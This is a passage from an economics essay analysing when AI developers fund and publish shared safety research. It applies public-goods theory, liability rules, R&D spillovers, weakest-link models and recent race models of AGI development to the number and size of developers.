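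In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) traced Olson's mistake to the cost of serving more people. In their example, a university department shares computer terminals. A $500 terminal provides a tenth of what a department of ten needs, so a professor would buy one only if full access were worth more than $5,000 to them. In a department of 100, the figure is $50,000. Olson's argument works there because each additional user needs more equipment, which isn't true of a published safety method.

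Oliver and Marwell argued that when extra users add no cost, larger groups do better because they are more likely to include someone unusually keen and able to pay. If one computer user in a hundred would pay for a network connection that everyone at a site could share, a site with ten users has about a 10 percent chance of getting it. The chance rises to about 60 percent with 100 users, and a site with 1,000 is almost certain to get it. A larger group may even need fewer contributors. In another of their examples, users who would give $5 on average want a $125 program. If everyone would give the same amount, 25 of them would have to contribute. If the amounts vary somewhat, the 20 most generous users could cover the cost in a group of 100, and the 16 most generous could in a group of 10,000.

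By this reasoning, each new AI developer raises the chance that at least one will care enough about safety to pay for research that everyone can use. This assumes that newcomers bring their own interests and money. Breaking up a large developer doesn't raise the chance if the pieces merely divide its existing stake.

Esteban and Ray (2001) raised a different objection in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*. They pointed out that rulers have long tried to divide their opponents, which would be strange if smaller groups were more effective. In their model, groups lobby against one another for a prize, and a group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Some or all of the prize may be private, meaning that each member's portion of it shrinks as the group grows. When a member's cost rises faster than the square of their effort, larger groups are more likely to win even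 if the whole prize is private. If the cost rises exactly with the square and the whole prize is private, group size has no effect. This matches the quadratic example, where each firm's portion of the benefit also shrinks as the number of firms grows.

Esteban and Ray studied contests between lobbies, which safety research is not, and deliberately left out members willing to pay for everything themselves. Their result is therefore more relevant to an industry of similar firms than to one with a dominant leader. In both cases, it is useful to know their point that each extra hour is harder to give than the last, as is each extra dollar when borrowing is hard. This difficulty rises more slowly for rich groups that can give money, which Esteban and Ray thought might explain why such groups' lobbies tend to be small and narrow.

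The theory also predicts too few contributors. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that, under the theory, the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Real charities have far more donors than this predicts, and Andreoni concluded that people must also give for other reasons. The logarithmic example is open to the same doubt. It predicts that only one firm will pay unless several tie for the largest stake, but several AI companies publish safety research. Rising costs or private rewards, such as recruits and reputation, could explain why more than one contributes.

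### When fragmentation reduces supply

Fragmentation reduces the supply in the logarithmic example because of four assumptions: firms decide separately, without an agreement to share costs; their contributions add up, so a dollar from one firm can replace a dollar from another; the split divides an existing stake into smaller ones; and each firm can buy more research at a constant price. The total did not fall in the quadratic example, which relaxes the last assumption, but that result requires every firm, however small, to be able to produce its first units almost free.

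That is hard to believe of a breakup. A developer with 100 safety researchers that splits into ten companies does not become ten companies with 100 researchers each. Suppose instead that each firm's research capacity is in proportion to its benefit share, so that a firm with a tenth of the industry's researchers sees its costs climb ten times as fast. A firm with share F then contributes F² × v, and the total is

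G = v × (the sum of the squared shares).

The shares here are fractions, so the sum of their squares runs from zero to one. If v is ten, a monopoly supplies ten units, four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent supply three, and ten equal firms supply one. The industry optimum is always ten units, so ten equal firms fall as far short of it as they did in the logarithmic example. Supply is now exactly proportional to the usual concentration index, and a merger of two followers would also increase it.

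The version that best fits AI development depends on what limits the research. When a developer expands a programme of outside grants, each extra dollar buys about as much research as the last, at least until good applicants run out, so the size of the largest stake matters most. Skilled researchers are scarcer than grant money. If developers all hire from the same pool, breaking up a company creates no new research capacity, and the smaller firms have less reason to use the capacity they have. An entrant that trained people from outside the field would add both a stake and capacity, so it could increase the amount of research supplied even while making the industry less concentrated.

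## What a leading developer gains and loses by sharing safety research

In the examples so far, a developer has paid for research and received its share of the benefit, with no other consequences. A real developer that publishes a safety method also helps its rivals, and it may win recruits or customers by publishing. Let S be the developer's stake, meaning the value it would lose in a catastrophe, and let r be the amount by which the shared research lowers the chance of one. J is the value of joint products, the private returns that come with the research. C is the cost of the research, and L is the profit the developer loses because its rivals have the method too. Paying for the research and giving it away is worthwhile if

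r × S + J − C − L > 0.

When J and L are zero, this is Olson's condition, because r × S is the developer's share of the group's gain.

### Sharing compared with keeping a method private

A developer can also do the research and keep the results. Suppose a developer with $300 billion at stake is considering a method that would cost $200 million. If it alone used the method, the chance of a catastrophe would fall by 0.05 percentage points, which it would value at $150 million. If its rivals used the method too, the chance would fall by 0.15 points, worth $450 million. Leaving joint products aside, the best choice depends on how much profit the developer would lose to rivals that had the method.

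| Profit lost by sharing | No research | Research kept private | Research shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 | −$50 million | $150 million |
| $275 million | 0 | −$50 million | −$25 million |
| $350 million | 0 | −$50 million | −$100 million |

If sharing costs $100 million in lost profit, the developer pays for the research and publishes it. If sharing costs $275 million, it doesn't start the research. But if it had already spent the $200 million on the research for some other reason, it would publish, because publishing would add another $300 million of protection and cost $275 million. If sharing cost $350 million, it would keep even a finished method to itself.

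Now suppose the method also makes the developer's model more reliable and brings in $120 million of extra profit. The developer now gains $70 million even if it keeps the research private, so it does the research in all three cases. It publishes whenever sharing would cost it less than $300 million, including any of the $120 million it would lose once rivals had the method. Much safety research probably starts as work a company wants for its own models, and the company then only has to decide whether to release it.

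### How much a company can lose

A company's owners can lose the money they invested, but they do not normally have to pay its debts themselves. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows how such a limit weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can pay only $30,000, and so has no more reason to prevent the accident than if the harm were $30,000. In Shavell's larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, even when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

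In the model, p(x) is the chance of an accident when the injurer spends x on care, and H is the harm an accident would do. The best amount of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × H.

If an injurer is indifferent to risk and must pay for any harm it causes, but its assets, y, are smaller than H, it will instead minimise x + p(x) × y. It takes no care when y is low enough, and above that level its care rises with its assets.

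Shavell found that the legal rule matters. If courts hold injurers liable only for negligence, an injurer that takes proper care escapes liability, so some injurers will take full care even though they could not pay for all the harm. A negligence rule could therefore make a developer more careful with its own model. It would do less for shared research, since a court is unlikely to find a company negligent for failing to fund its rivals' safety work.

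Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* objects that models like Shavell's consider only the assets a company has now. A company that goes bankrupt also loses its future profits, so its market value, which reflects the profits investors expect, is a better measure of its stake. According to Trout, in early 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, was worth a few trillion dollars. Both start-ups later raised money at far higher valuations, so the table adds a stake of $1 trillion. It uses $2 trillion as a round figure for Alphabet. Each entry is the most a developer would pay for research that lowered the chance of losing its whole stake by a given number of percentage points.

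| Stake | 0.001 points | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $600,000 | $6 million | $60 million | $600 million |
| $300 billion | $3 million | $30 million | $300 million | $3 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| $2 trillion | $20 million | $200 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |

These are large sums even for companies that spend heavily on research. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, so $300 million would have been about 6 percent of that budget. But the amounts differ more between columns than between rows, and nobody knows which column a given piece of research belongs in.

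The stake may also be smaller than the company's value. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, and much of its other business might survive a catastrophe that ended its AI business. If Alphabet were worth $2 trillion and lost 15 percent of that, its stake would be $300 billion, the same as for a start-up worth $300 billion that lost everything. A government might also rescue companies it considered vital to the economy or national security. Trout thinks the prospect of a rescue could make developers less cautious, but notes that a public backlash strong enough to bring harsh regulation would make a rescue less likely.

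Start-ups have another reason to discount the danger. A company that is losing money can fail by falling behind its competitors long before any catastrophe occurs, and Trout expects this threat to matter more to many of them. The company that moves fastest may also underestimate the risk most. If so, the leader might put a lower value on r than its more cautious rivals, even when it has more to lose.

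### Harm to everyone else

Suppose a catastrophe would cost all the developers together $1 trillion, including $300 billion for the leader, and would cost everyone else $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the world produces in a year. A $250 million project that lowered the chance of this catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $300 million to the leader, $1 billion to the industry and $31 billion to the world. The leader would get 30 percent of the industry's benefit, which is more than the 25 percent needed to cover the project's cost, so the project passes Olson's test and the leader pays. If the same project cost $400 million, no developer would pay for it alone, even though the benefit to the world would be more than 75 times the cost.

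The gap is wider when the leader can choose how much research to buy. Suppose each doubling of research spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.07 percentage points, which is the previous section's logarithmic pattern with a tenth of the benefit.

| Whose losses count | Stake | Best amount of research |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's | $300 billion | $300 million |
| The whole industry's | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
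| Everyone's | $31 trillion | $31 billion |

The leader funds 30 percent of the industry optimum but only about 1 percent of the social optimum. Merging every developer into one company would raise spending to $1 billion, still only about 3 percent of the social optimum. The $31 billion estimate of the social optimum is probably too high, because there are too few skilled researchers for spending on that scale to keep producing the same returns. Even if the world could use only $3 billion of research well, the leader would fund just a tenth of it.

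If the leader cared even slightly about outsiders, counting each dollar of harm to them as a one-cent loss of its own, the $30 trillion would add $300 billion to its stake and double the research it funds. Askell and colleagues expect that motives other than profit will rarely push a company away from responsible development. A severe enough catastrophe might also kill the people who run a developer, a loss that the company's market value does not include. A calculation based on profit alone may therefore greatly understate what a company would pay for safety research.

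### Business stealing

The term L covers what economists call business stealing, in which one firm gains by taking customers or a lead from another. A shared safety method can cause this in several ways. Rivals that receive the method free can spend the money they save on making their models more capable. They can also sell to customers, such as banks, that had considered their models too unreliable. The method may also make their models more useful.

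Reinforcement learning from human feedback did all of this after researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published their version in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a language model trained with human feedback to those from its earlier GPT-3 model, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT came out later that year, and rivals used the same kind of training for their own chatbots. In 2017 there was no chatbot market from which to estimate L, and a company deciding whether to publish a method today may be just as unable to predict its commercial value. If a method lets rivals build more powerful systems sooner, it may also undo some of the reduction in risk, so r can shrink while L grows.

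A company often has the least reason to share its most commercially valuable research. A developer that stopped its models from making things up, for example, would have good reason to keep the solution private. It could share a method useful only against rare catastrophes without losing much business, because the method would win few customers for a rival. But the method would also win few customers for the developer, so the avoided loss and joint products would have to cover the cost of the research.

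Keeping a method secret preserves a developer's lead only until rivals learn it. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and Trout considers the loss of staff a real problem for AI companies there. Dario Amodei helped write the 2017 paper while at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. If a method is worth $20 million a month to a developer while rivals lack it, and they would learn it after six months anyway, publishing it immediately costs the developer $120 million. If the developer could keep it secret for two years, publishing it immediately would cost $480 million.

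L also depends on how much it matters to be first. According to Askell and colleagues, the first company can tie customers to its product and acquire scarce hardware, data and researchers before others do. But later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies that Askell and colleagues cite find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Where that is true, a leader gives up less by publishing.

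### When research helps rivals

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, studied how much research firms do when some of it reaches their competitors. Their model has two identical firms whose research lowers their production costs. A fraction β of each firm's research benefits the other free of charge. If the firms do x₁ and x₂ units of research, and c is what it would cost to make one item without any, firm 1 makes each item for

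c − x₁ − β × x₂.

The cost of a firm's research rises with the square of the amount it does. The firms first choose how much research to do and then compete for sales.

An extra unit of research by firm 1 lowers firm 2's costs by β, which helps firm 2, but it also lowers firm 1's own costs, which makes firm 1 a tougher competitor. The combined effect on firm 2's output is proportional to 2β − 1, so firm 1's research hurts firm 2 when β is below one half and helps it when β is above one half. A firm acting alone ignores this effect. If the two firms agree on how much research to do while still competing for sales, they take it into account, so they do less research than they would separately when β is below one half and more when it is above.

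The table applies their formulas to a market with invented costs and demand, and gives the units of research that each firm does.

| Fraction of research that reaches the rival | Firms decide separately | Firms agree on research | Best for firms and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.4 | 7.2 | 18.3 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 13.2 | 43.3 |

At 90 percent, the agreement nearly doubles research but still produces less than a third of the best amount. A full merger would raise research further, to 15.3 units, but the merged firm would sell nearly a quarter less than the two firms would under the research agreement.

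Published safety research belongs near the bottom of this table because rivals can use most of it. In a correction to the article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) added that general, early-stage research tends to spill over more than work on a specific product. They also suggested treating β as something that circumstances and agreements can change. An AI developer changes β by choosing whether to publish.

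In this model, a firm acting alone has no reason to raise β. Suppose that only one firm in the table's market has done research, which has lowered its costs by 10 units. If it let its rival use all of that research, its profit from sales would fall by 16 percent and the rival's would rise by 49 percent. Their combined profit would rise by about 8 percent, so the rival could pay enough for the research to leave both firms better off. A developer might therefore make up for its lost lead by selling a safety method, but a rival that cared little about safety might refuse to buy it.

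D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model leaves out the risk of catastrophe. An AI developer that fears a catastrophe has a reason to help its rivals that the firms in the model lack, because its own survival may depend on how safe its rivals' AI systems are.

### One discovery and many users

In the last two sections' examples, the supply of research was the sum of every developer's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. The level of a best-shot good is the largest single contribution, and the level of a weakest-link good is the smallest. *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* (Brooks) retells Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good, a low island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. Water coming over the lowest wall floods everyone, however high the other walls are.

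Discovering a safety method is close to a best-shot good. Once one developer has found and published a method that works, a second developer adds little by finding it again. Varian showed in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost provides such a good and the rest contribute nothing. The same holds when members' contributions add up, so the conclusions about the largest stake still apply. But discovery is not a pure best-shot good, because a second project can help when nobody knows beforehand which will succeed. If each of two independent projects has a 30 percent chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent.

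Using the method is closer to a weakest-link good, since one careless developer could cause the catastrophe. Suppose four developers would choose safety levels of 40, 30, 20 and 10 for their own models, in proportion to their stakes. In a strict weakest-link good, everyone gets a level of 10, and the leader gains nothing by spending more to go higher. If the leader publishes a method that halves the cost of safety, the smallest developer will choose 20, and everyone's protection doubles. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows that lowering even one member's costs benefits everyone. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to give the method to the developer least able to produce it.

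Free riding is also harder with a weakest-link good. Suppose two developers would each gain 2 if both used a safeguard, and using it costs each of them 1. If both use it, each gains 1 overall. If only one does, it loses 1 and the other gains nothing, so neither can benefit by leaving the job to its rival. Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with ordinary public goods, groups underprovide weakest-link goods less and best-shot goods more. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern of free riding in experiments.

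But a second stable outcome is possible, in which neither developer uses the safeguard because each expects the other not to. Varian found that this outcome disappears if one member acts first and the other can see what it did. A leader that publishes a safeguard and visibly uses it on its own models could therefore persuade a hesitant rival to follow.

Sharing safety research would not make a rival more careful if that rival sees nothing to gain from it. A free method lowers the cost of being careful, but it does not increase a developer's potential losses or convince it that the danger is real. If the smallest developer in the example had chosen a level of 0.1, halving its costs would raise everyone's protection only to 0.2. According to Bengio and colleagues, most measures for managing AI risk were still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them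 legal requirements.

Each additional developer therefore raises the chance that someone will pay for safety research, but also the chance that someone will ignore it. If each developer independently had a 5 percent chance of being dangerously careless, the chance that at least one would be is about 19 percent with four developers and 40 percent with ten. Varian similarly found that when members' costs differ, adding members makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, and less reliable if it depends on the member who makes the least effort.

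The weakest-link picture can exaggerate one careless developer's power. Brooks objected that a worried islander could build a wall around all of their own land and stay dry whatever the neighbours did. AI developers can protect themselves from some dangers this way, such as by defending their own computers against a rival's runaway system, but not from a pandemic or from public hostility to the whole industry. A careless developer whose models are years behind may also be unable to do serious harm, but the best followers are much closer to the leaders than that.

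The law can supply some of the motivation that developers lack. Varian showed that making developers pay for any harm they cause does not generally produce the best level of a weakest-link good. A negligence rule can, because it sets a definite standard of care for every developer and penalizes those that fall short. Published research could help courts and regulators set that standard, since it is easier to require a safeguard that every developer can obtain. The value of r for a published method may therefore depend as much on governments as on the developer that paid for it.

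### Recruits, reputation and other private returns

Joint products work much like Olson's selective incentives, since only the developer that does or publishes the research receives them. But an organisation has to create selective incentives and offer them to its members, while joint products come from the contribution itself.

Among the joint products of safety research, more reliable AI systems have the clearest commercial value. They give a developer a reason to do the research but not to publish it, since a rival that copies the improvement takes away the advantage. The benefits to recruiting and reputation are more likely to depend on publication.

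Researchers often want people outside their company to know about their discoveries. A company that lets them publish may be able to hire them for less, and one that forbids it may lose them. In November 2023, as Trout recounts, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit after the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. That dispute was not about publishing research, but it shows how much power skilled staff can have over a developer. In the example with a $200 million method, the developer that would lose $275 million to its rivals was $25 million short of having reason to do the research and share it. If permission to publish saved it $1 million on each of 50 researchers, the $50 million total would be enough for it to go ahead.

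Publishing can also help a developer prove that its models are safe. Askell and colleagues point out that customers cannot pay more for a safer AI system if they cannot tell how risky it is. A developer that expects to do well on a safety test can publish the test so that customers can compare its model with others, but a developer that expects to do badly has reason to withhold it. Customers also judge the industry as a whole, so some of the reputation that a developer earns is a public good shared with its rivals.

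Influence over rules can reduce L as well as increase J. Askell and colleagues describe Microsoft's call for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards for facial recognition. A company that wants to be careful loses less by doing so when the law makes its competitors pay for the same precautions. An AI developer that publishes a method gives regulators something specific to require, and if they adopt it, the developer already knows how to comply. The developer may then favour rules that suit its own systems, even if other rules would do more to prevent a catastrophe.

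The other joint products can also distort the choice of research. Customers reward work on faults they notice, and researchers may prefer problems their peers find interesting. None of these returns depends on r, so a developer can profit from publishing work that hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe. The returns don't require a large stake either, so a small developer that gains $25 million in recruits and reputation from a $20 million project has reason to fund it even if its share of the avoided loss is close to zero.

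## Models of AI developers that race under a shared risk

In the examples so far, each developer moves at a fixed speed and chooses only how much safety research to buy. But a developer that obtains a safer method may respond by moving faster, and so may its rivals. Economists have built several models of this race, most of which cover how fast firms develop AI and how much each spends on the safety of its own systems. When safety research advances in these models, it usually advances at a rate that no firm chooses or pays for, so the models apply to shared safety research only indirectly. They can show how the number of developers affects the danger, and how much protection a new method still gives once everyone has responded to it.

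The most recent of these models appeared in the autumn of 2026, during an argument over pacing, which means slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of other AI companies called for a slowdown in September, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon joined them. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. There is also the practical objection that a rival may overtake any company that slows down.

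*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) was an early formal model of that objection. In the model, teams give up safety for speed because arriving first is so valuable. Each team decides once and cannot react to what the others do. Later models keep this trade-off but describe the firms' resources, the prize and the way danger builds up in more detail.

### A fixed pool of resources

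Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that success ends in catastrophe. Putting more into safety therefore delays the firm's arrival at AGI.

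When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. AGI arrives sooner, and a catastrophe is more likely when it arrives. This adds to the case against fragmentation. In the earlier logarithmic example, dividing the industry gave each firm less reason to fund research for everyone. Here, dividing it also leads firms to put fewer resources into the safety of their own systems.

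In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though success has a negative expected value. Suppose that AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost every firm $300 billion, and that a safe success would be worth $100 billion to the winner. Winning is then worth $70 billion minus $90 billion, an expected loss of $20 billion. But a firm that drops out still faces the $90 billion expected loss when a rival succeeds, so it would prefer to win. Dziuda gives the same explanation in a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work.

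Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, according to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety because developers have room to pursue both speed and safety, but with many firms they make a catastrophe more likely. A free safety method works partly like extra resources, since the recipient no longer has to develop it itself. If the comparison holds, a leader that shares its safety methods with rivals does more good in a concentrated industry than in a crowded one, where the rivals would put more of the savings into speed.

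### Why a larger disaster may not slow the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, follows the same reasoning for two rivals that are each ready to deploy AGI. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, H the harm it would do to each rival, W the value of winning and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes the whole market, the rival that deploys first expects

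(1 − p) × W − p × H − I,

and the other expects

−p × H.

The expected harm is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Going first is better whenever (1 − p) × W is greater than I, however large H is. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the first line is positive. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, because rivals deploy there even though they expect a net loss. The table assumes deployment costs $10 billion.

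| Chance of catastrophe | Harm to each rival | Rivals deploy if winning is worth more than | Deployment pays only if winning is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 billion | $20 billion | $120 billion |
| 50% | $200 billion | $20 billion | $220 billion |
| 20% | $100 billion | $12.5 billion | $37.5 billion |

Doubling the harm does not delay deployment, and it doubles the width of the suicide region. Reducing the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 20 percent narrows the region from $100 billion to $25 billion, but rivals will then deploy for a smaller prize.

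The harm still matters to a decision to pay for safety research, even though it cancels out of the decision to deploy. If one of the two rivals is going to deploy anyway, each would pay up to $1 billion for research that lowered the chance of a $100 billion loss by one percentage point. The research has to be available to both, because either might be the one that deploys. Tan points out that a catastrophe in the two-player game costs twice what each player counts, so in Olson's terms each has a benefit share of one half. A race that neither can stop could therefore remove their reasons to wait and still leave both with a strong reason to fund shared safety research.

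Sharing safety research could also weaken one motive for racing. A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to deploy first. Tan calls this the saviour premium and finds it in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. Suppose such a developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent if it deploys and 50 percent if its rival does. With $100 billion at stake, deploying first saves it an expected $10 billion, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy for any prize. If it published its precautions and the rival adopted them, the premium would disappear, and it would deploy only for a prize above about $17 billion.

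Tan's result depends on the rival deploying as soon as it can, so it compares deploying today with letting the rival deploy today and leaves out the possibility that both wait for more research. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race has begun and mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk can produce restraint even during a race, because the firms in their model observe each other and can respond. In these models, the prospect of a larger disaster can therefore deter developers, but it may not deter those that no longer expect their rivals to wait.

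### What a developer counts when it considers a delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds a numerical model of a race among several identical developers. The race starts with the first AI that automates the engineering side of AI research and ends with the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power it devotes to research on more capable models. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, every developer keeps a business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but does not guarantee it.

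Safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later model less dangerous, so delay has a benefit. Gan calls this benefit the value of a month, defined as the amount by which one more month of delay would lower the total hazard of the whole period. Hazard adds up over time, and a total of 0.12 means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Delay also adds hazard, because the world spends longer exposed to models that are already dangerous. In Gan's main case, the added knowledge lowers the total hazard by more than the longer exposure raises it.

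Let M be the value of a month and N the number of developers. If one developer waits a month, it removes M / N of hazard, since its models account for only one Nth of the total. All N businesses become safer, but the developer counts only the gain to its own. In other words, its benefit share is 1/N. Against this it sets the cost of receiving its profits a month later, d, and the damage to its odds of winning the prize. That damage depends on k, the advantage that a month's head start gives, and on w, the prize's share of the industry's total value. The developer accepts the delay if

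M / N ≥ d + k × w × (N − 1) / N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that the value of a month has to clear:

M ≥ N × d + k × w × (N − 1).

A rule that delayed every developer equally would leave their odds unchanged and reduce the hazard by the full M. The industry would accept such a rule if M were at least d.

With three developers, Gan sets d at 0.25 percent a month, k at 0.075 and w at one half. The hurdle is then about 8.3 percent, made up of 0.75 percent for the developers' impatience and their neglect of each other's losses, plus 7.5 percent for the prize. Under the common rule it is 0.25 percent. Most of the difference comes from business stealing, since a month's lead only moves the prize from one developer to another.

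A low benefit share still does harm of its own. Gan calculated that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent if each developer counted all the hazard it added but still competed for the prize. It would fall to 12 percent if the prize no longer rewarded speed but each developer still counted only a third of the hazard, and to 6 percent under a common rule. The low benefit share and the race multiply each other's effects, so how much of the danger is attributed to each depends on which is removed first. The most that concentration could do for the benefit share is make developers care about the whole industry's losses, which would leave much of the danger in place as long as they still raced for the prize.

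### Two, three and four developers

An additional developer raises the hurdle because each developer then counts a smaller fraction of the hazard and has one more rival to win the prize from.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
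| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The four developers would go faster if they could, but they have reached the limit set by the 5 percent reserved for safety.

These figures describe a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates of the real risk. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the choice of three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI scenarios. Gan also assumed that three racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research and chose k to produce that behaviour, so the row for three racing developers is almost entirely an input. The rows for two and four are results, but they depend on the same assumptions.

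The results depend heavily on the starting risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the racing hurdle is only 1.7 percent a month. Below a starting risk of about 12 percent, no value of k makes three developers settle on half their computing power, because impatience and the low benefit share alone push them past it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although the risk during an all-out race should be higher. The model also understates what developers would lose under the common rule, because their payoffs leave out income earned during the race. In the model, they lose little except time by almost stopping capability research for nearly six years.

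In this model, a fourth developer adds its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among more firms. The same distinction matters in the earlier theory of public goods, where adding a contributor with new money can raise the supply of research, while splitting an existing contributor lowers it. In the race, however, both changes increase the danger.

It is less certain that each developer races harder as others join. The table is based on the assumption that the hazard from each developer's models shrinks as the number of developers grows, so that four developers working at a given pace are no more dangerous than three. Gan also tried the more natural assumption that every developer brings a fixed hazard of its own. Under that assumption, the hurdle is 7.5 percent with two developers, 8.3 percent with three, 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent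 with five. Each developer still wants to take the prize from its rivals, but the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value as more businesses join, so research shares can fall. The total risk still rose in every case that Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because there were more sources of danger.

### When one developer holds back

Gan found that if one of the three developers cut its capability research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its two rivals would slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. With milder restraint, one developer acting alone would achieve only a slightly larger share of the common rule's benefit. If it limited itself to 10 percent, the risk would fall to 68 percent, whereas a rule holding all three to 10 percent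 would reduce it to 52 percent.

By Gan's formula for the prize, finishing about four years behind its rivals would reduce the developer's chance of winning from one in three to about 1 percent. For the same reason, a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not last. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it leaves the race unchanged.

When one of N developers shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down in response only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times one developer's ordinary business. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times the business, and with four, more than eight times. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. UChicago Harris reports that in their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down,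 which can leave all of them better off.

Fudenberg and Koh show that whether a leading firm benefits from slowing down can depend heavily on what its rival does later. In one of their numerical examples, a firm with a small lead slows to a safe pace. If the rival also slows down after catching up, both stay safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gains only a short period of safety and loses its lead. Its payoff is then 0.3396, slightly below the 0.3448 it would get by racing at once. This small difference is enough to sustain a race that both firms would prefer to avoid.

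Firms also need to see what their rivals are doing. A firm that can hide its best models until release can build a lead before anyone reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that longer delays in observing rivals make restraint harder to sustain over a middle range of risk. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. A published method for measuring a rival's progress could therefore lower the chance of a catastrophe without making any single model safer.

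Gan also considers a different kind of openness, in which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. No developer could then get ahead, because each one's research would advance them all. In the model, this slows the developers to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is slower and less complete, and any research kept private restores the incentive to race. The result also depends on every developer publishing, since one that published alone would give up its lead while its rivals kept theirs.

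### What better safety research does to the race

In Gan's model, safety research has a yield, the amount of knowledge it produces each month. Raising the yield makes every later AI model less dangerous, but it also changes how fast developers choose to go.

| Yield of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if speed stays the same | Capability research that developers choose | Chance of catastrophe after they adjust |
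|---|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Main case | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% |

A 25 percent improvement would lower the risk by 12 percentage points if developers kept the same speed. But they speed up and finish about a month sooner, so the risk falls by only 9 points. Over the range of improvements in the table, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain in safety. Developers also speed up if they do more safety work. When Gan raised the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, capability research rose to 75 percent and the risk fell to 54 percent.

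Developers also race harder when the yield of safety research is lower than in the main case. Waiting is most valuable at intermediate yields. If safety research hardly works, waiting for more of it is pointless, and if it works very well, little danger remains for another month of waiting to remove.

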